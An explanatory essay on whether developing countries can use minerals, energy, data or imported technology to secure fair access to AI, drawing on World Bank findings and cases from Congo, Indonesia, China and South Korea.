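Some governments hope to trade minerals for secure access to AI. The World Bank finds that raw materials rarely give developing countries this bargaining power, because most lack the plants to process what they mine. Unprocessed ore is valuable mainly to those who own refineries. Some deposits would also cost too much to mine.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. But most of the cobalt goes to refineries in China and then into batteries, so the ban put little pressure on the companies that make AI chips or models. Negotiations with Ukraine over its minerals did not stop the United States from suspending Ukraine's access to satellite images.

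Indonesia did better by banning exports of nickel ore in 2020, which required companies to process the ore inside the country. It gained factories, and its exports of processed nickel grew enormously. But the American research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three quarters of the country's refining capacity.

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which gives it bargaining power. Its export licensing caused shortages of rare-earth magnets in 2025. In July of that year the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and the American commerce secretary linked the decision to a deal on magnets. Few developing countries have comparable bargaining power.

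Energy gives a host country some leverage after foreign companies have invested. A data centre is hard to move once built, so the host can demand more tax or a share of the computing power. Economists call this an "obsolescing bargain", because the terms the investor first obtained become harder to enforce. But investors know the risk, and the World Bank expects them to respond by making shorter commitments and transferring fewer skills. A clear initial agreement that reserves some capacity for local hospitals and universities would probably be worth more to the host than the ability to change the terms later.

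Data has a similar weakness. Many countries produce a lot of it, but it is scattered among government offices and dozens of languages, few of which have enough speakers to attract a developer. The World Bank suggests that countries with similar interests bargain together. It also recommends using open models and several suppliers, and helping to set technical standards, but accepts that some dependence will remain.

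### Countries that grew rich on imported technology

Almost every country imports most of its technology. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum estimated in *Trade in Ideas* (1996) that the rich countries of the OECD, apart from the United States, got almost all of their productivity growth from ideas developed abroad. Wolfgang Keller's 2004 survey of the research put the foreign share at 90% or more for most countries. Importing technology does not in itself make a country poor, since Denmark and Singapore import most of theirs and are rich.

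South Korea's mobile phone industry grew while depending on foreign technology. In the 1990s it adopted a network technology from the American company Qualcomm and paid royalties of roughly 5% of the price of each phone. Korean companies paid billions of dollars in royalties, but they became leading exporters of phones and earned far more than they paid. South Korea also challenged the terms. In 2016 its competition authority fined Qualcomm about 1 trillion won, then around $865 million, over its licensing practices.

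The World Bank warns that trying to own every layer of AI can become a "development trap", because each country that builds its own system loses the savings of a large shared market and has less money for health and schools. For a country like Malawi, paying a foreign supplier is usually better than having no AI.

Hosted AI differs from those earlier imports in two ways. First, a factory that bought a foreign machine could keep running it after a quarrel with the seller, but the provider of a hosted model can cut off access at once. Second, Korean engineers learned from the technology they licensed, and their companies later developed their own. A clerk who sends forms to a hosted model learns how to use it but not how to build or repair one. Engineers who adapt an open model to Chichewa learn those skills, so their work is closer to what South Korea did.
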